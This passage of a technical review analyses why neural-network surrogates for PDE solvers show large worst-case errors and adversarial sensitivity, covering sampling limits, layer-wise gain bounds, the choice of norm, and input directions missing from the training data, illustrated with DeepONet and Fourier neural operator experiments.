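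The proof relies on the holes between samples. Any $m$ points a method chooses leave a hole about $m^{-1/d}$ wide. A ReLU network can form a bump that fits inside the hole and is zero everywhere else. This function and the zero function are both zero at every sample point, so the method returns the same answer for both. That answer is wrong by at least half the height of the bump for at least one of them. The limit on the weights restricts how steep the bump can be, so a narrower bump must also be lower. The guaranteed error therefore shrinks only in proportion to $m^{-1/d}$ as $m$ grows.

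The same bump adds little to a root-mean-square error because it occupies so little volume. For that kind of error, the number of samples needs to grow only polynomially with $d$.

The theorem shows that every method fails on some function in the class, but Berner and colleagues leave open whether failure is typical. It covers only ReLU networks, and the number of samples it requires depends on how large the weights may be. If the squares of the weights in each layer sum to at most 1, a version of the theorem has $\Omega = 1/24$. With 15 inputs, this version requires less than one sample when the permitted error is above about 0.00009, and about $10^{14}$ samples when it is 0.00001.

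Knowing more about the function can remove the difficulty. The heat equation is linear, so 101 solver runs, one for each sensor, would determine the map from initial to final temperatures for every input. *Tight $L_\infty$ Sample Complexity for Low-Degree and Sparse Boolean Polynomials* (van Doornmalen, Molina and colleagues, 2026) shows that for degree-2 polynomials of bounded size whose variables take only two values, the number of noisy samples needed for accuracy on every input grows as the cube of the number of variables. Such knowledge helps only if the training method uses it, and standard training of a general-purpose network does not.

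Solution operators are even harder, because their inputs are functions, which can vary in infinitely many independent ways. In *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators*, Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025) studied operators that DeepONets or Fourier-type networks can approximate accurately with few weights. They examined how fast a guaranteed error of the form $CN^{-\beta}$ can fall as the number $N$ of solved examples grows. For the root-mean-square error, $\beta$ can be at most 1/2, so halving the guaranteed error takes at least about four times as many examples. For the largest error over an infinite-dimensional set of inputs, no method can guarantee such a rate with any positive $\beta$, although the error may still shrink as $N$ grows.

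Small networks can already represent these operators well, so a larger network would not solve the problem. The examples do not contain enough information to identify the right operator. Part of the proof shows that for any $N$ points in a $d$-dimensional unit cube, at least half of the cube differs from each of them by more than $\tfrac14 N^{-1/d}$ in at least one coordinate. With 101 dimensions and a million points, that distance is 0.22. Supplying derivatives at the sampled points would not help, because a bump hidden between those points has zero derivatives there too. Grohs and colleagues point out that better rates exist for holomorphic operators, which are smooth enough to have convergent power series.

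One alternative, used in *Worst-case Nonlinear Regression with Error Bounds* (2026), is to train surrogates with guaranteed error bounds by using a global optimiser to find where the error is greatest. The guarantee holds only if the optimiser finds the true maximum, which may limit the method to small problems.

### Errors between the training points

Large errors between samples also appear in ordinary training. Berner and colleagues trained a network on 1,000 random samples of the function $\log(\sin(50x)+2) + \sin(5x)$. The network's mean error was 0.0028, but its largest error was 0.19, or 68 times the mean. The function has only one input, so the scarcity of samples in high dimensions cannot explain the large error.

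*The gap between theory and practice in function approximation* (Adcock and Dexter, 2020) reports spikes in networks that fitted their training data closely. One network, with 20 hidden layers of 200 units, had a mean squared training error of $5\times10^{-7}$, or a typical error of 0.0007 at the training points, but still had a sharp spike near $x = 0.2334$. A network with 800 units per layer had several spikes, even though the data contained no noise.

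In another experiment, Berner and colleagues trained networks to learn functions that were themselves small random networks. This time the true function had spikes between the samples, and the trained network missed them. The largest error was 0.0027, about seven times the root-mean-square error. A spike in a surrogate network makes it respond to a perturbation when the solver does not, while a missed spike makes it fail to respond when the solver does. Both are excess sensitivity, and neither affects the error at the training points.

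Adcock and Dexter also found that trained networks can be less accurate on average than they could be in theory. On a very smooth function of eight variables, their networks reached at most three correct digits, while a polynomial method called compressed sensing reached nearly eight. They measured the relative root-mean-square error, which does not show how large the worst errors were. On a less smooth function, the best networks were about five times as accurate as the polynomials. Adcock and Dexter also proved that a specially designed network and training procedure can match compressed sensing on smooth functions, which suggests that standard training causes the shortfall.

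### What carries over from image classification

A surrogate differs from an image classifier in that its correct output changes with the input and its error usually varies continuously. A classifier makes an error when a perturbation moves the image across a boundary between two of its labels. To apply a result about classifiers to a surrogate, one has to choose a threshold $t$ and count an input as a failure when $\|E(a)\| > t$. Only failures at a high threshold are large deviations. If $t = 0.1$, an increase in error from 0.099 to 0.101 crosses the threshold but does little harm.

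With that change, one geometric result carries over. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, applied the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to classifiers. Suppose each of $n$ input values varies independently, with a normal distribution of standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $\mu$ of the inputs are failures, with $\mu$ below one half. At least half of all inputs then lie within a distance

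$$-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

of a failure, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The inequality holds for any set of failures, so it does not matter which model produced them. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) proves a similar result for points on a high-dimensional sphere.

For one failure in a million, the distance is $4.75\sigma$, whatever the number of dimensions. A typical input is much farther from the mean, at about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. On a grid of a million points, $4.75\sigma$ corresponds to a root-mean-square change of less than 0.5% of $\sigma$ per point. Half of all inputs can therefore lie very close to failures that are too rare for a test to find.

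Ford and colleagues found that real image classifiers come close to this limit. For an image made of 3,072 numbers, if the decision boundary is straight and noise of typical total size 5.54 causes errors 1% of the time, the nearest error is only 0.23 away from the clean image. Most of the images they tested roughly followed this relationship between error rate and distance.

A classifier can be sensitive partly because the problem itself is sensitive, as with the string near resonance. In *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin describe a classifier that labels points on a high-dimensional sphere by hemisphere. In 10,000 dimensions, at least 99% of the points are within 0.1 of the plane that separates the hemispheres. A small perturbation can move any of these points across the plane, which changes both the correct label and the label a perfect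 classifier gives.

The inequality is much less informative for smooth inputs, which are common in physical problems. Grohs and colleagues give the example of a random function made of sine waves, in which the coefficient of wave $j$ has standard deviation $1/j$. The largest standard deviation is 1, so the inequality implies that half of the inputs lie within 4.75 of a one-in-a-million failure. But that distance is more than three times the typical size of an input, 1.28, so the inequality gives no reason to expect a failure near inputs like these.

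## How a network's layers amplify a small change

A network calculates its output in a series of layers, and each layer can enlarge or shrink a perturbation before passing it on. If many layers each enlarge it slightly, the total amplification can be large.

### Following a perturbation through the layers

In a plain network, layer $k$ takes a list of numbers $h_{k-1}$, multiplies it by a weight matrix $W_k$, adds a list of constants $c_k$ and applies an activation function $\rho$ to each entry:

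$$h_k = \rho(W_k h_{k-1} + c_k).$$

The last layer usually leaves out $\rho$. When a small perturbation $\delta$ enters the first layer, the matrix turns it into $W_1\delta$. The constants drop out because they are the same with and without the perturbation. The activation function then multiplies each entry by its slope at that entry's current value. For ReLU the slope is 1 for positive values and 0 for negative ones, so some entries pass unchanged and the others vanish. If the diagonal matrix $D_k$ holds the slopes of layer $k$, the Jacobian of a network with $L$ layers is

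$$J = W_L D_{L-1} W_{L-1} \cdots D_1 W_1.$$

The slopes depend on the input, which is why a network's Jacobian varies from one input to another.

The largest gain of a matrix is its largest singular value, also called its spectral norm $\|W\|$. The slopes of common activation functions such as ReLU and tanh never exceed 1, so the network's gain is at most the product of the layers' norms,

$$\|W_L\|\,\|W_{L-1}\| \cdots \|W_1\|.$$

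*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) derives this standard bound, which holds for perturbations of any size. Ten layers with a gain of 1.5 each allow a total gain of up to $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, and twenty allow up to about 3,300.

The actual gain is usually much lower than 58, because reaching 58 requires the perturbation leaving each layer to have exactly the pattern that the next layer amplifies most. Suppose one layer multiplies its two inputs by 1.5 and 0.5, and the next multiplies them by 0.5 and 1.5. The bound is 2.25, but every perturbation shrinks to 0.75 of its size. For ten wide, square layers with independent random weights and no activation functions, each with a largest gain of 1.5, the largest gain of the whole product is only about 0.3, according to random matrix theory. Activation functions usually lower the gain further. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz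 Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls the product bound "overly conservative" because it doesn't take into account that the slopes of the activation functions lie between 0 and 1.

In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) found that the bound for ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier, was about 40 orders of magnitude above the largest gain at any image they sampled. In a small classifier with only two inputs, which they could search more thoroughly, the largest gain was 136 at the training points and 144 among a million points spread over the whole input region, while the bound was 389. Transformers have no such bound, because their attention layers multiply quantities that both depend on the input and so have no largest gain over all inputs.

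Training tends to raise the gain. Khromov and Singh trained two networks to classify simple one-dimensional signals, and the largest gain at the training inputs grew 63-fold in one and 40-fold in the other. They saw similar growth when they trained with a squared-error loss, the usual choice for surrogates.

A surrogate for a sensitive problem, such as the string near resonance, needs a high gain. Limiting layer norms, one of the proposed remedies, can therefore do harm if the limits are too strict.

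### The worst direction and a random direction

The singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ of the Jacobian are its gains in a set of input directions at right angles to one another. A random perturbation has a little of each direction. If there are $n$ inputs, its root-mean-square gain is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \cdots + \sigma_n^2}{n}} = \frac{\|J\|_F}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where the Frobenius norm $\|J\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the entries of $J$. The worst gain is $\sigma_1$. The two are equal if all the singular values are equal. If only one is non-zero, the worst gain is $\sqrt n$ times the random one.

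For the rod with 101 sensors, the true solution of the heat equation at time 1 has a gain of 0.91 in the worst direction and 0.12 in a random one, because only the few broadest waves survive. A perfect surrogate would have the same ratio, more than seven, so a large ratio alone is not evidence of a fault. The comparison therefore has to use the Jacobian of the error operator, $J_E$, in place of $J$.

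A single output number that depends on many inputs is the extreme case, because its Jacobian has one row and therefore only one non-zero singular value. This is why aligned changes had so much more effect than random ones in the FGSM example with 101 sensors. Suppose now that the output is a weighted sum of 10,000 inputs, each weight is 0.01 or −0.01, and each input changes by 0.001. If every change has the same sign as its weight, the contributions add up to

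$$10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.001 = 0.1.$$

With random signs, the output typically moves by $\sqrt{10{,}000} \times 0.01 \times 0.001 = 0.001$. This change would have to be 100 standard deviations from its mean to match the effect of the aligned perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues used this kind of sum to argue that adversarial examples do not require a strongly nonlinear network. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that linear classifiers tolerate random noise larger than the worst-case perturbation by a factor proportional to the square root of the number of inputs.

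However, a small perturbation can be harmful even when a network has only one input. One network that Zhang and colleagues tested takes only the temperature of hot quark matter. At most temperatures, FGSM still caused a larger error than random changes of equal size, because the error rises faster when the temperature is shifted in one direction than in the other. At a temperature of 0.24 GeV, the random changes caused the larger error, because the error rose in the gradient's direction only over a very short distance and the FGSM perturbation overshot it.

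### What happens when the grid becomes finer

Many solution operators are integrals. For the rod, the temperature at place $x$ is

$$u(x) = \int_0^1 k(x,y)\,a(y)\,dy \approx \sum_i k(x,y_i)\,\Delta y\; a(y_i),$$

where $k(x,y)$ is the influence of the initial temperature at $y$. Each input has the weight $k\,\Delta y$, so the weights shrink in proportion to the grid spacing. On a grid 100 times finer, there are 100 times as many inputs with weights 100 times smaller, and an aligned perturbation has the same total effect.

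A network's weights don't have to shrink this way. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) point out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that training normally starts from random weights of size about $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ inputs, which keeps the signal's typical size steady from layer to layer. For 10,000 inputs, this size is 0.01, as in the example above. The table shows the effect of refining that example's grid to a million points while each input still changes by 0.001.

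| How the weights change | Weight at a million inputs | Aligned signs | Random signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the spacing, $1/n$ | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| As in standard initial weights, $1/\sqrt n$ | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Not at all | 0.01 | 10 | 0.01 |

With standard initial weights, a test with random noise gives the same result on both grids, although the worst case has become ten times larger. The shape of the perturbation also matters. The influence $k$ in the heat equation varies smoothly, so its aligned perturbation is smooth too. Random weights change sign from point to point, which makes their aligned perturbation a fine ripple. This ripple barely changes the true solution, so nearly all of the network's response to it is excess.

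Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that, for small perturbations, the worst-case increase grows as $\sqrt n$ in a wide class of untrained ReLU networks. In their experiments with image classifiers, this growth persisted after training and faded only when they strongly penalised large gradients. They also found larger gradients at test images than at training images, and suggest that, away from the training data, a network may partly keep its initial gradients.

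These results apply most directly to a DeepONet, whose branch network has a separate weight for each sensor. In a Fourier neural operator, the Fourier transform averages over the grid, and the learned weights apply to frequencies instead of grid points. Refining the grid alone therefore does not increase the effect of an aligned perturbation.

### How the choice of norm changes the claim

"A perturbation of size 0.001" can mean several things. For the weighted sum of 10,000 inputs, the worst output change depends strongly on which one a test uses:

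| What the limit of 0.001 applies to | Worst perturbation | Output change |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change at any input | Every input moves by 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Root-mean-square change | Every input moves by 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Euclidean length $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$ | Every input moves by 0.00001 | 0.001 |
| Sum of absolute changes | One input moves by 0.001 | 0.00001 |

The results differ by a factor of 10,000 for the same network, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes the norm and the size limit in its definition of an adversarial example.

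Whether networks with more inputs are more fragile also depends on the norm. With $n$ inputs and weights of size $1/\sqrt n$, the worst effect grows as $\sqrt n$ under a limit on the largest or root-mean-square change, but does not grow under a limit on Euclidean length. For physical fields, a limit on the root-mean-square change is usually more natural. If a solver samples the same smooth disturbance at 100 times as many grid points, the disturbance's root-mean-square size barely changes, while its Euclidean length grows tenfold.

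When the output is a whole field, it needs a norm too. The largest singular value of the Jacobian is the worst gain only if both norms are Euclidean. Sun lists two other common cases. If both are maximum norms, the worst gain is the largest row sum of absolute entries, and the worst perturbation matches the signs of that row. If both norms sum absolute values, the worst gain is the largest column sum of absolute entries, and the worst perturbation changes only one input. The rod's true gain at time 1 rises from 0.91 to 0.999 when measured in the maximum norm, and the worst perturbation then warms every interior point equally.

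### How a local change spreads over the whole output

A change at one sensor can alter the entire output field. This is often correct. For example, heat from one point on a rod reaches the whole rod. Whether the network's response matches the true one depends on the learned weights, and different network designs spread the change in different ways.

A **spectral layer**, used in Fourier neural operators, keeps only the low frequencies of its input and multiplies each by a weight. A spike at one grid point contains every frequency equally, so the layer turns it into a wavy pattern across the whole domain. For example, if there are 1,024 points and the layer keeps the average and the 12 lowest frequencies with weights of 1, a spike of height 1 becomes a ripple with a peak of 0.024. This layer passes a smooth perturbation at one of the kept frequencies in full. For a single field, the largest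 gain of this step is the size of its largest frequency weight.

The layer's pointwise path does not remove fine ripples, and the activation function can turn them into a smoother signal. If a ripple of amplitude $A$ oscillates around zero, ReLU cuts off its lower half and leaves a signal whose average is $A/\pi$. The next spectral layer keeps that average. This happens only where values are close to ReLU's kink at zero. Elsewhere, ReLU either leaves a small ripple unchanged or removes it.

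A **recurrent encoder** reads the sensors one after another and updates an internal state at each step. Every part of the prediction depends on the final state. With 100 sensors, a change at the first one passes through 99 further updates. It grows by a factor of about 125 if each update multiplies it by 1.05, but less than 1% of it remains if each multiplies it by 0.95. Gated recurrent units (GRUs), a common type of recurrent encoder, keep every entry of the state between −1 and 1, so a growing change eventually levels off.

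A DeepONet computes its output as a **branch–trunk product**, so a perturbation acts only through the coefficients $b_j$. Each basis function $t_j$ usually extends over the whole domain, so changing even one coefficient changes the solution almost everywhere. The change is always a combination of the basis functions, so a network with few of them can respond only in a few shapes, some of which may be wrong for the perturbation. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026), a study of four heat-exchanger surrogates, attributes field-wide errors from a single altered input to this kind of spreading and reports that a small fixed basis also limited the largest error.

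### The "uncertainty principle" of neural networks

The layer-by-layer account shows how large gains can arise, but not that they must. Zhang and Meng (2024), in *Quantum-Inspired Analysis of Neural Network Vulnerabilities*, argue that vulnerability is intrinsic to neural networks, by analogy with the limit on knowing both the position and the momentum of a quantum particle. They fix the correct label and treat the network's loss $l$, the quantity that training reduces, as a function of the input $X$. They then rescale it so that its square integrates to 1 over the input space:

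$$\psi(X) = \frac{l(X)}{\sqrt{\int l(X)^2\,dX}}.$$

Let $\Delta x_i$ be the standard deviation of input $i$ under the density $\psi^2$, and let $\Delta p_i$ be the root-mean-square slope $\sqrt{\int (\partial\psi/\partial x_i)^2\,dX}$. The claimed relation is

$$\Delta x_i\,\Delta p_i \ge \tfrac12.$$

(Their derivation leaves out the factor $-i$ in the quantum momentum operator, which would make the variance of the slope negative. Restoring it gives the formula above.)

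This is Heisenberg's inequality, which holds for any smooth function that decays fast enough at large distances. The proof uses no property of neural networks, so the inequality cannot explain why a network would be less stable than a solver.

The rescaling also removes the size of the error, which matters most for regression. Suppose a surrogate with one input has error $c\,e^{-x^2/4}$, and the error is used as the loss. Then $\Delta x = 1$ and $\Delta p = 1/2$ for every positive $c$, so their product is exactly at the limit. But the largest error is $c$ and the steepest slope is about $0.43c$, so both can shrink towards zero together. With $c = 0.001$, the surrogate is accurate and stable everywhere.

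The inequality can even fail when the inputs are bounded, as they are in most physical problems. If the loss is constant for inputs between 0 and 1, its slope is zero there and so is the product. To make the integral of $l^2$ finite, Zhang and Meng consider only inputs where the loss is below some large constant, but this cut-off does not make the loss fall to zero at the edges.

Their experiments used only image classifiers and estimated the two spreads by varying one pixel at a time while holding the others at an average value. *On the uncertainty principle of neural networks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a longer version of the argument, compares ordinary accuracy with accuracy under PGD as training continues. On small colour photographs, ordinary accuracy rose and accuracy under attack fell in all three networks. On handwritten digits, both rose in two of the three. In one of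 those two, ordinary accuracy rose from 98.65% to 99.57% and accuracy under attack from 90.88% to 98.27%. The paper attributes this to the networks not yet having reached the limit. That explanation makes the principle compatible with either outcome, so the inequality does not predict the trade-off observed on colour photographs. For regression, the inequality holds for a suitable error function but puts no lower limit on excess sensitivity.

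### The University of Iowa analysis

In *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) propose that a classifier is fragile because it bases its decision on only a small part of the relevant information. Their theorems are narrower than the claim in a University of Iowa (2026) press release, which describes the finding as showing that deep networks are "fundamentally limited" on high-dimensional data.

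The main results concern linear networks and random data. In one, each input is $x = Az$, where $A$ is a random $d \times d$ matrix and $z$ is a list of $d$ values, each +1 or −1. The label is the last entry of $z$, and the network outputs it exactly for all $2^d$ inputs. With high probability, inputs with different labels are at least a constant multiple of $\sqrt d$ apart, so a classifier that picks the nearest valid input tolerates perturbations of that order. But a perturbation with an average size of about 1.6, whatever $d$ is, completely flips the network's output.

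Changing the last entry of $z$ moves $x$ along the last column of $A$, which has length about $\sqrt d$. But the network's output must not depend on the other entries of $z$, so it responds only to the part of that column perpendicular to all the other columns. This part typically has length about 1, and an attacker needs to change $x$ only along it.

For nonlinear networks, Gao and colleagues obtain the same $\sqrt d$ ratio to first order by assuming that, in the trained network, the gradients of two outputs and the difference between two classes are independent random directions. They do not derive this assumption from training. They also tested a large image classifier on four photographs of English springer spaniels. Perturbations that changed the label to Afghan hound were 6–8% as long as half the distance to the closest Afghan hound photograph, compared with a predicted 3–8%. This half-distance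 is only a stand-in for the unknown tolerance of an ideal classifier.

The linear theorem has a different meaning for regression. Suppose the task is to recover the last entry of $z$ for any $x$, and the solver calculates it from $A^{-1}x$. The network calculates the same value, so it is correct at every perturbed input and has no excess sensitivity. Its response is large because the problem is ill-conditioned. The network seems fragile only when compared with a rule that rounds each input to the nearest valid one, which requires a known, discrete set of valid inputs.

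The premise about outputs does not carry over directly either. An earlier version of the hypothesis, in *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers* (Xie, Yi and colleagues, 2019), starts from a digit classifier's reduction of 784 pixels to 10 labels. Many surrogates instead return a field with at least as many numbers as the input. Some do compress the input internally, as a DeepONet does when it turns sensor readings into coefficients. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, by Barsbey, Ribeiro and colleagues, finds that compressible networks can develop a few highly sensitive directions. But discarding information can also be correct, as when a solver smooths its input.

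One part of the Iowa argument does apply to regression. Suppose that a single output should change by $D$ between two inputs a distance $\ell$ apart, and the network gets both values right. Its average slope along the line between them is $D/\ell$. If its gradient has constant length and makes a constant angle $\theta$ with that line, the length must be

$$\frac{D}{\ell\cos\theta}.$$

With $\cos\theta = 0.1$, the gradient is ten times as steep as the slope along the line. If it stays that steep, a perturbation along the gradient produces the whole change $D$ within a tenth of the distance. If the true gradient points along the line, the true function has none of this extra steepness. The network can be this steep even when its values at the two inputs are accurate, because those values determine only the average slope between the inputs and do not constrain the slope at right angles to the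 line.

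## Input directions missing from the training data

Fitting the training data accurately constrains a network's slope only in the directions in which the training inputs differ from one another. Inputs to scientific surrogates are often smooth curves, and a smooth curve sampled at 100 points has far fewer than 100 independent ways to vary. In such cases, the training data don't constrain how the network responds to changes in most directions.

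### The two-input case

Suppose a surrogate has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the true solution is simply $S = x_1$. In every training example, $x_2$ happens to be zero. Unit $i$ of the first layer computes

$$z_i = w_{i1}x_1 + w_{i2}x_2 + c_i$$

before applying its activation function. By the chain rule, the derivative of the training loss $l$ with respect to the weight on $x_2$ is

$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial w_{i2}} = \frac{\partial l}{\partial z_i}\,x_2 = 0.$$

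Gradient descent therefore never changes $w_{i2}$. The weight keeps its random initial value, no matter how long training lasts or how many examples there are.

For example, training might end with the network

$$G(x_1,x_2) = \rho(x_1 + 3x_2) - \rho(-x_1 + 2x_2),$$

where $\rho$ is ReLU and the weights 3 and 2 are left over from the start. When $x_2 = 0$, this equals $x_1$ exactly, so the test error is zero. But at $(1,\,0.1)$ the network gives 1.3 instead of 1, an excess gain of 3, and at $(-1,\,0.1)$ it gives −1.2 instead of −1, an excess gain of 2. Different starting weights would have produced different gains with the same test error.

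This failure is harder to detect than a rare spike, which a large enough random test set will include. Inputs with $x_2 \neq 0$ have probability zero under the training distribution, so no test set from that distribution will contain one.

### Smooth curves on a fine grid

In practice, the missing direction is usually a combination of sensors whose individual readings all vary during training. For example, Huang and colleagues trained a physics-informed DeepONet on the Poisson equation, $-u'' = f$ with $u(0)=u(1)=0$. This is the Helmholtz equation with $\kappa = 0$, and it gives the shape of a stretched string under a steady load $f$. They used 100 loads, all polynomials of degree 3, with 100 sensor readings each. A cubic has four coefficients, so these inputs occupy only 4 of the 100 dimensions.

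For any cubic, five neighbouring readings at evenly spaced points satisfy

$$f_i - 4f_{i+1} + 6f_{i+2} - 4f_{i+3} + f_{i+4} = 0.$$

Suppose a network is trained only on cubics, each sampled by 100 equally spaced sensors. Any five consecutive readings then satisfy $u_1 - 4u_2 + 6u_3 - 4u_4 + u_5 = 0$. The network could add any multiple of the left side to its output without changing its prediction for any cubic. If the multiple is 1 and the five readings change by 0.05 with alternating signs, the output changes by $16 \times 0.05 = 0.8$. With 100 sensors, there are 96 independent combinations of readings that equal zero for every cubic, and the training data do not constrain the network's response to any of them.

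The argument from the two-input case also applies here. The gradient for each unit's first-layer weights is a sum of multiples of the training inputs, so plain gradient descent can move the weights only within the four dimensions that the cubics span. Huang and colleagues used Adam, a common variant that rescales the step for each weight separately, which can move the weights out of those four dimensions. But the training loss does not depend on the weights' components outside those dimensions, so reducing the loss does not push these components towards correct values.

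Physics-informed training penalises the residual $-G(f)'' - f$ only at the training loads, so it does not supply the missing information either. A network can satisfy the equation for every cubic and violate it badly for a cubic with an added ripple.

The heat-equation inputs have no strict limit on their dimension, but in effect they are almost as restricted. Huang and colleagues drew them from a Gaussian random field, a distribution over random curves, with a correlation length equal to the length of the rod. If $s$ is the distance from the rod's midpoint, the usual form of this field can be written as

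$$a = e^{-s^2/2}\sum_{n=0}^{\infty} \xi_n\,\frac{s^n}{\sqrt{n!}},$$

where the $\xi_n$ are independent standard normal numbers. Since $s$ lies between −0.5 and 0.5, the terms shrink very quickly. The first four account for all but about 0.002% of the variance, even though the network receives 101 numbers.

A direction in which the inputs vary only slightly is almost as bad as a missing one. If a linear surrogate with a single output has a weight that is wrong by $v$ in some direction, and the training inputs have standard deviation $\sigma$ in that direction, the mistake contributes $\sigma|v|$ to the root-mean-square test error. The gradient that would correct it is proportional to $\sigma^2 v$, so after $t$ steps of size $\eta$ the mistake shrinks to about $e^{-\eta\sigma^2 t}$ of its original size. A direction with $\sigma = 0.001$ therefore takes a million times as many steps to learn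 as one with $\sigma = 1$. A mistake of $v = 10$ in the first direction adds only 0.01 to the test error, but a perturbation of 0.05 in that direction changes the output error by 0.5.

### Theory for data in a subspace

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, analysed networks whose training data all lie in a linear subspace of the input space. They proved that ordinary gradient training leaves the network with large gradients in directions perpendicular to that subspace, so small perturbations in those directions can change a classifier's decision.

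The network has $d$ inputs and $m$ hidden ReLU units. The first-layer weights start as independent normal numbers with variance $1/d$. Each unit's output weight is $1/\sqrt m$ or $-1/\sqrt m$ and stays fixed during training. Suppose the training data lie in a subspace of dimension $d-\ell$. Only the components of the first-layer weights inside that subspace affect training, so the other components keep their random initial values and are independent of everything the network learns.

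At a given training input, suppose $k$ of the units are active, meaning that ReLU passes their values on. In each missing direction, the slope of the output is a sum of $k$ independent random terms, each with variance $1/(md)$. Over all $\ell$ missing directions, the gradient therefore has a length of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{m\,d}}.$$

If half the units are active and nearly all directions are missing, this is about 0.7. Neither a wider network nor more data from the same subspace reduces it.

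If the gradient has length 0.7, a perturbation needs a Euclidean length of about 1.4 to change the output by 1, as long as roughly the same units stay active. An input made of 100 numbers of size 1 has length 10, so this is a change of 14%. With a million such numbers, it is 0.14%. If we instead measure the perturbation by its root-mean-square size, the output change per unit of perturbation is $\sqrt d$ times the gradient's length, where $d$ is the number of inputs. For 100 inputs, this is about 7.

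Melamed and colleagues also show that smaller starting weights, or a penalty on the squared weights, can reduce the gradients in missing directions. Both make the network's output depend less on those directions, which is appropriate only where the true solution also depends little on them.

### Tests on a physics-informed DeepONet

Huang and colleagues measured how errors change when perturbations leave the training directions. For the Poisson, heat and Burgers equations, their search could change each sensor reading independently, by up to 0.05 or 0.10. For the Helmholtz equation, it could change only the coefficients of the ten sine waves that make up the force, by up to 5% or 10% of the force's overall size. The errors below are relative to a reference solution recomputed for each perturbed input, and the gains are for the smaller limit. All values are averages over five training runs.

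| Problem | Error, no perturbation | Error, smaller limit | Error, larger limit | Network gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 0.066 | 7.91 | 15.6 | 9.72 | 0.0084 |
| Heat | 0.012 | 0.540 | 1.06 | 9.64 | 0.113 |
| Burgers (viscosity 0.01) | 0.064 | 0.434 | 0.892 | 1.64 | 0.328 |
| Helmholtz ($\kappa = 3.5\pi$) | 0.326 | 0.347 | 0.368 | 0.0140 | 0.0143 |

For Poisson, the error at the smaller limit was nearly eight times the size of the correct solution. The network's gain was more than 1,000 times the true gain, compared with 86 times for heat and 5 times for Burgers. The absolute errors for Poisson and heat were about the same, because the two networks had nearly equal gains. Poisson's relative error was larger because its solutions are small. Even the broadest sine wave in the load produces a solution that is smaller by a factor of $\pi^2$, or about 10.

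Doubling the limit roughly doubled the error in the first three problems and left the gains almost unchanged. Leftover weights would produce this nearly constant slope, whereas with a narrow spike between training points the error would stop growing once the input reached the peak. The Poisson gain of 9.72 is also of the same order as the 7 from the two-layer theory, although the agreement can only be rough because the DeepONet has more layers, a different activation function and a whole field as its output.

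The low true gains of the crafted perturbations show that they were rough. For the Poisson equation, the true gain is 0.10 for the broadest sine wave and about 0.01 for independent random noise on this grid. The crafted perturbations had a true gain of 0.0084, so the broadest wave made up less than 1% of their squared size.

Burgers is an intermediate case. Its training inputs contain some of every wave, but the tenth wave's typical amplitude is only about 0.03% of the first's. The theory does not predict how large the gain should be in directions with such small amplitudes in the training data. The network's excess gain was 1.38, much smaller than for Poisson or heat.

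The Helmholtz network's training data covered every input direction. Its input was a list of coefficients for ten waves. All ten coefficients varied in training, and the one that varied least still varied about a fifth as much as the one that varied most. Perturbations made from the same ten waves barely raised the network's error, both at $\kappa = 3.5\pi$ and at the two wavenumbers closer to resonance. At $\kappa = 3\pi + 0.1$, the error rose from 0.177 to 0.182. At $\kappa = 3.5\pi$, the Helmholtz network was also the least accurate of the four networks on unperturbed inputs, so lower test error did not imply lower sensitivity.

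The contrast supports the missing-direction explanation but does not isolate it, because the tests differ in other ways. The difference in equation is probably the least important, since Poisson and Helmholtz are closely related and neither is ill-conditioned at these settings. The input encoding matters more, because a gradient of a given length produces ten times the root-mean-square gain with 100 sensors that it would with ten coefficients. Dividing the Poisson gain by ten still leaves it over 100 times too large, so the encoding cannot account for the whole gap. The limits also differ, with one applying to each sensor reading and the other to the total size of the coefficients. A cleaner experiment would use a single Poisson network and compare equally large perturbations inside and outside the space of cubics.

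### The frequency of the worst perturbations

Sun found a similar pattern with Fourier neural operators. For Burgers and Navier–Stokes, searches that maximised the error relative to the solver's solution produced visibly finer ripples than searches that compared the network's output with a fixed reference. Viscosity damps fine ripples in the true solution, so most of the network's response to them is error.

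For the Burgers equation with viscosity 0.01, Sun took the input directions that the Jacobians amplify most and split each into waves, numbered from broadest to finest, on a grid that can represent 512 of them. In the four leading directions of both the network and the solver, the first two waves held at least half the energy. In the leading direction of the error operator, the running total of energy reached half at around wave 80, and in the next three directions it did so between waves 232 and 355. The training inputs were noise smoothed over a length of 0.03, which leaves the 80th wave and all finer ones with less than a millionth of the broadest wave's amplitude, so the error operator's leading directions were practically missing from the training data.

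Yet the excess gains in these directions were only 0.03 to 0.04, compared with 1.38 for the network's largest gain. This is probably because fine ripples enter the Fourier neural operator only through its pointwise path, which treats all frequencies alike, so training on smooth inputs also constrains the response to rough ones. The seven error directions after the leading one each had an average gain of 0.031, which fits this explanation.

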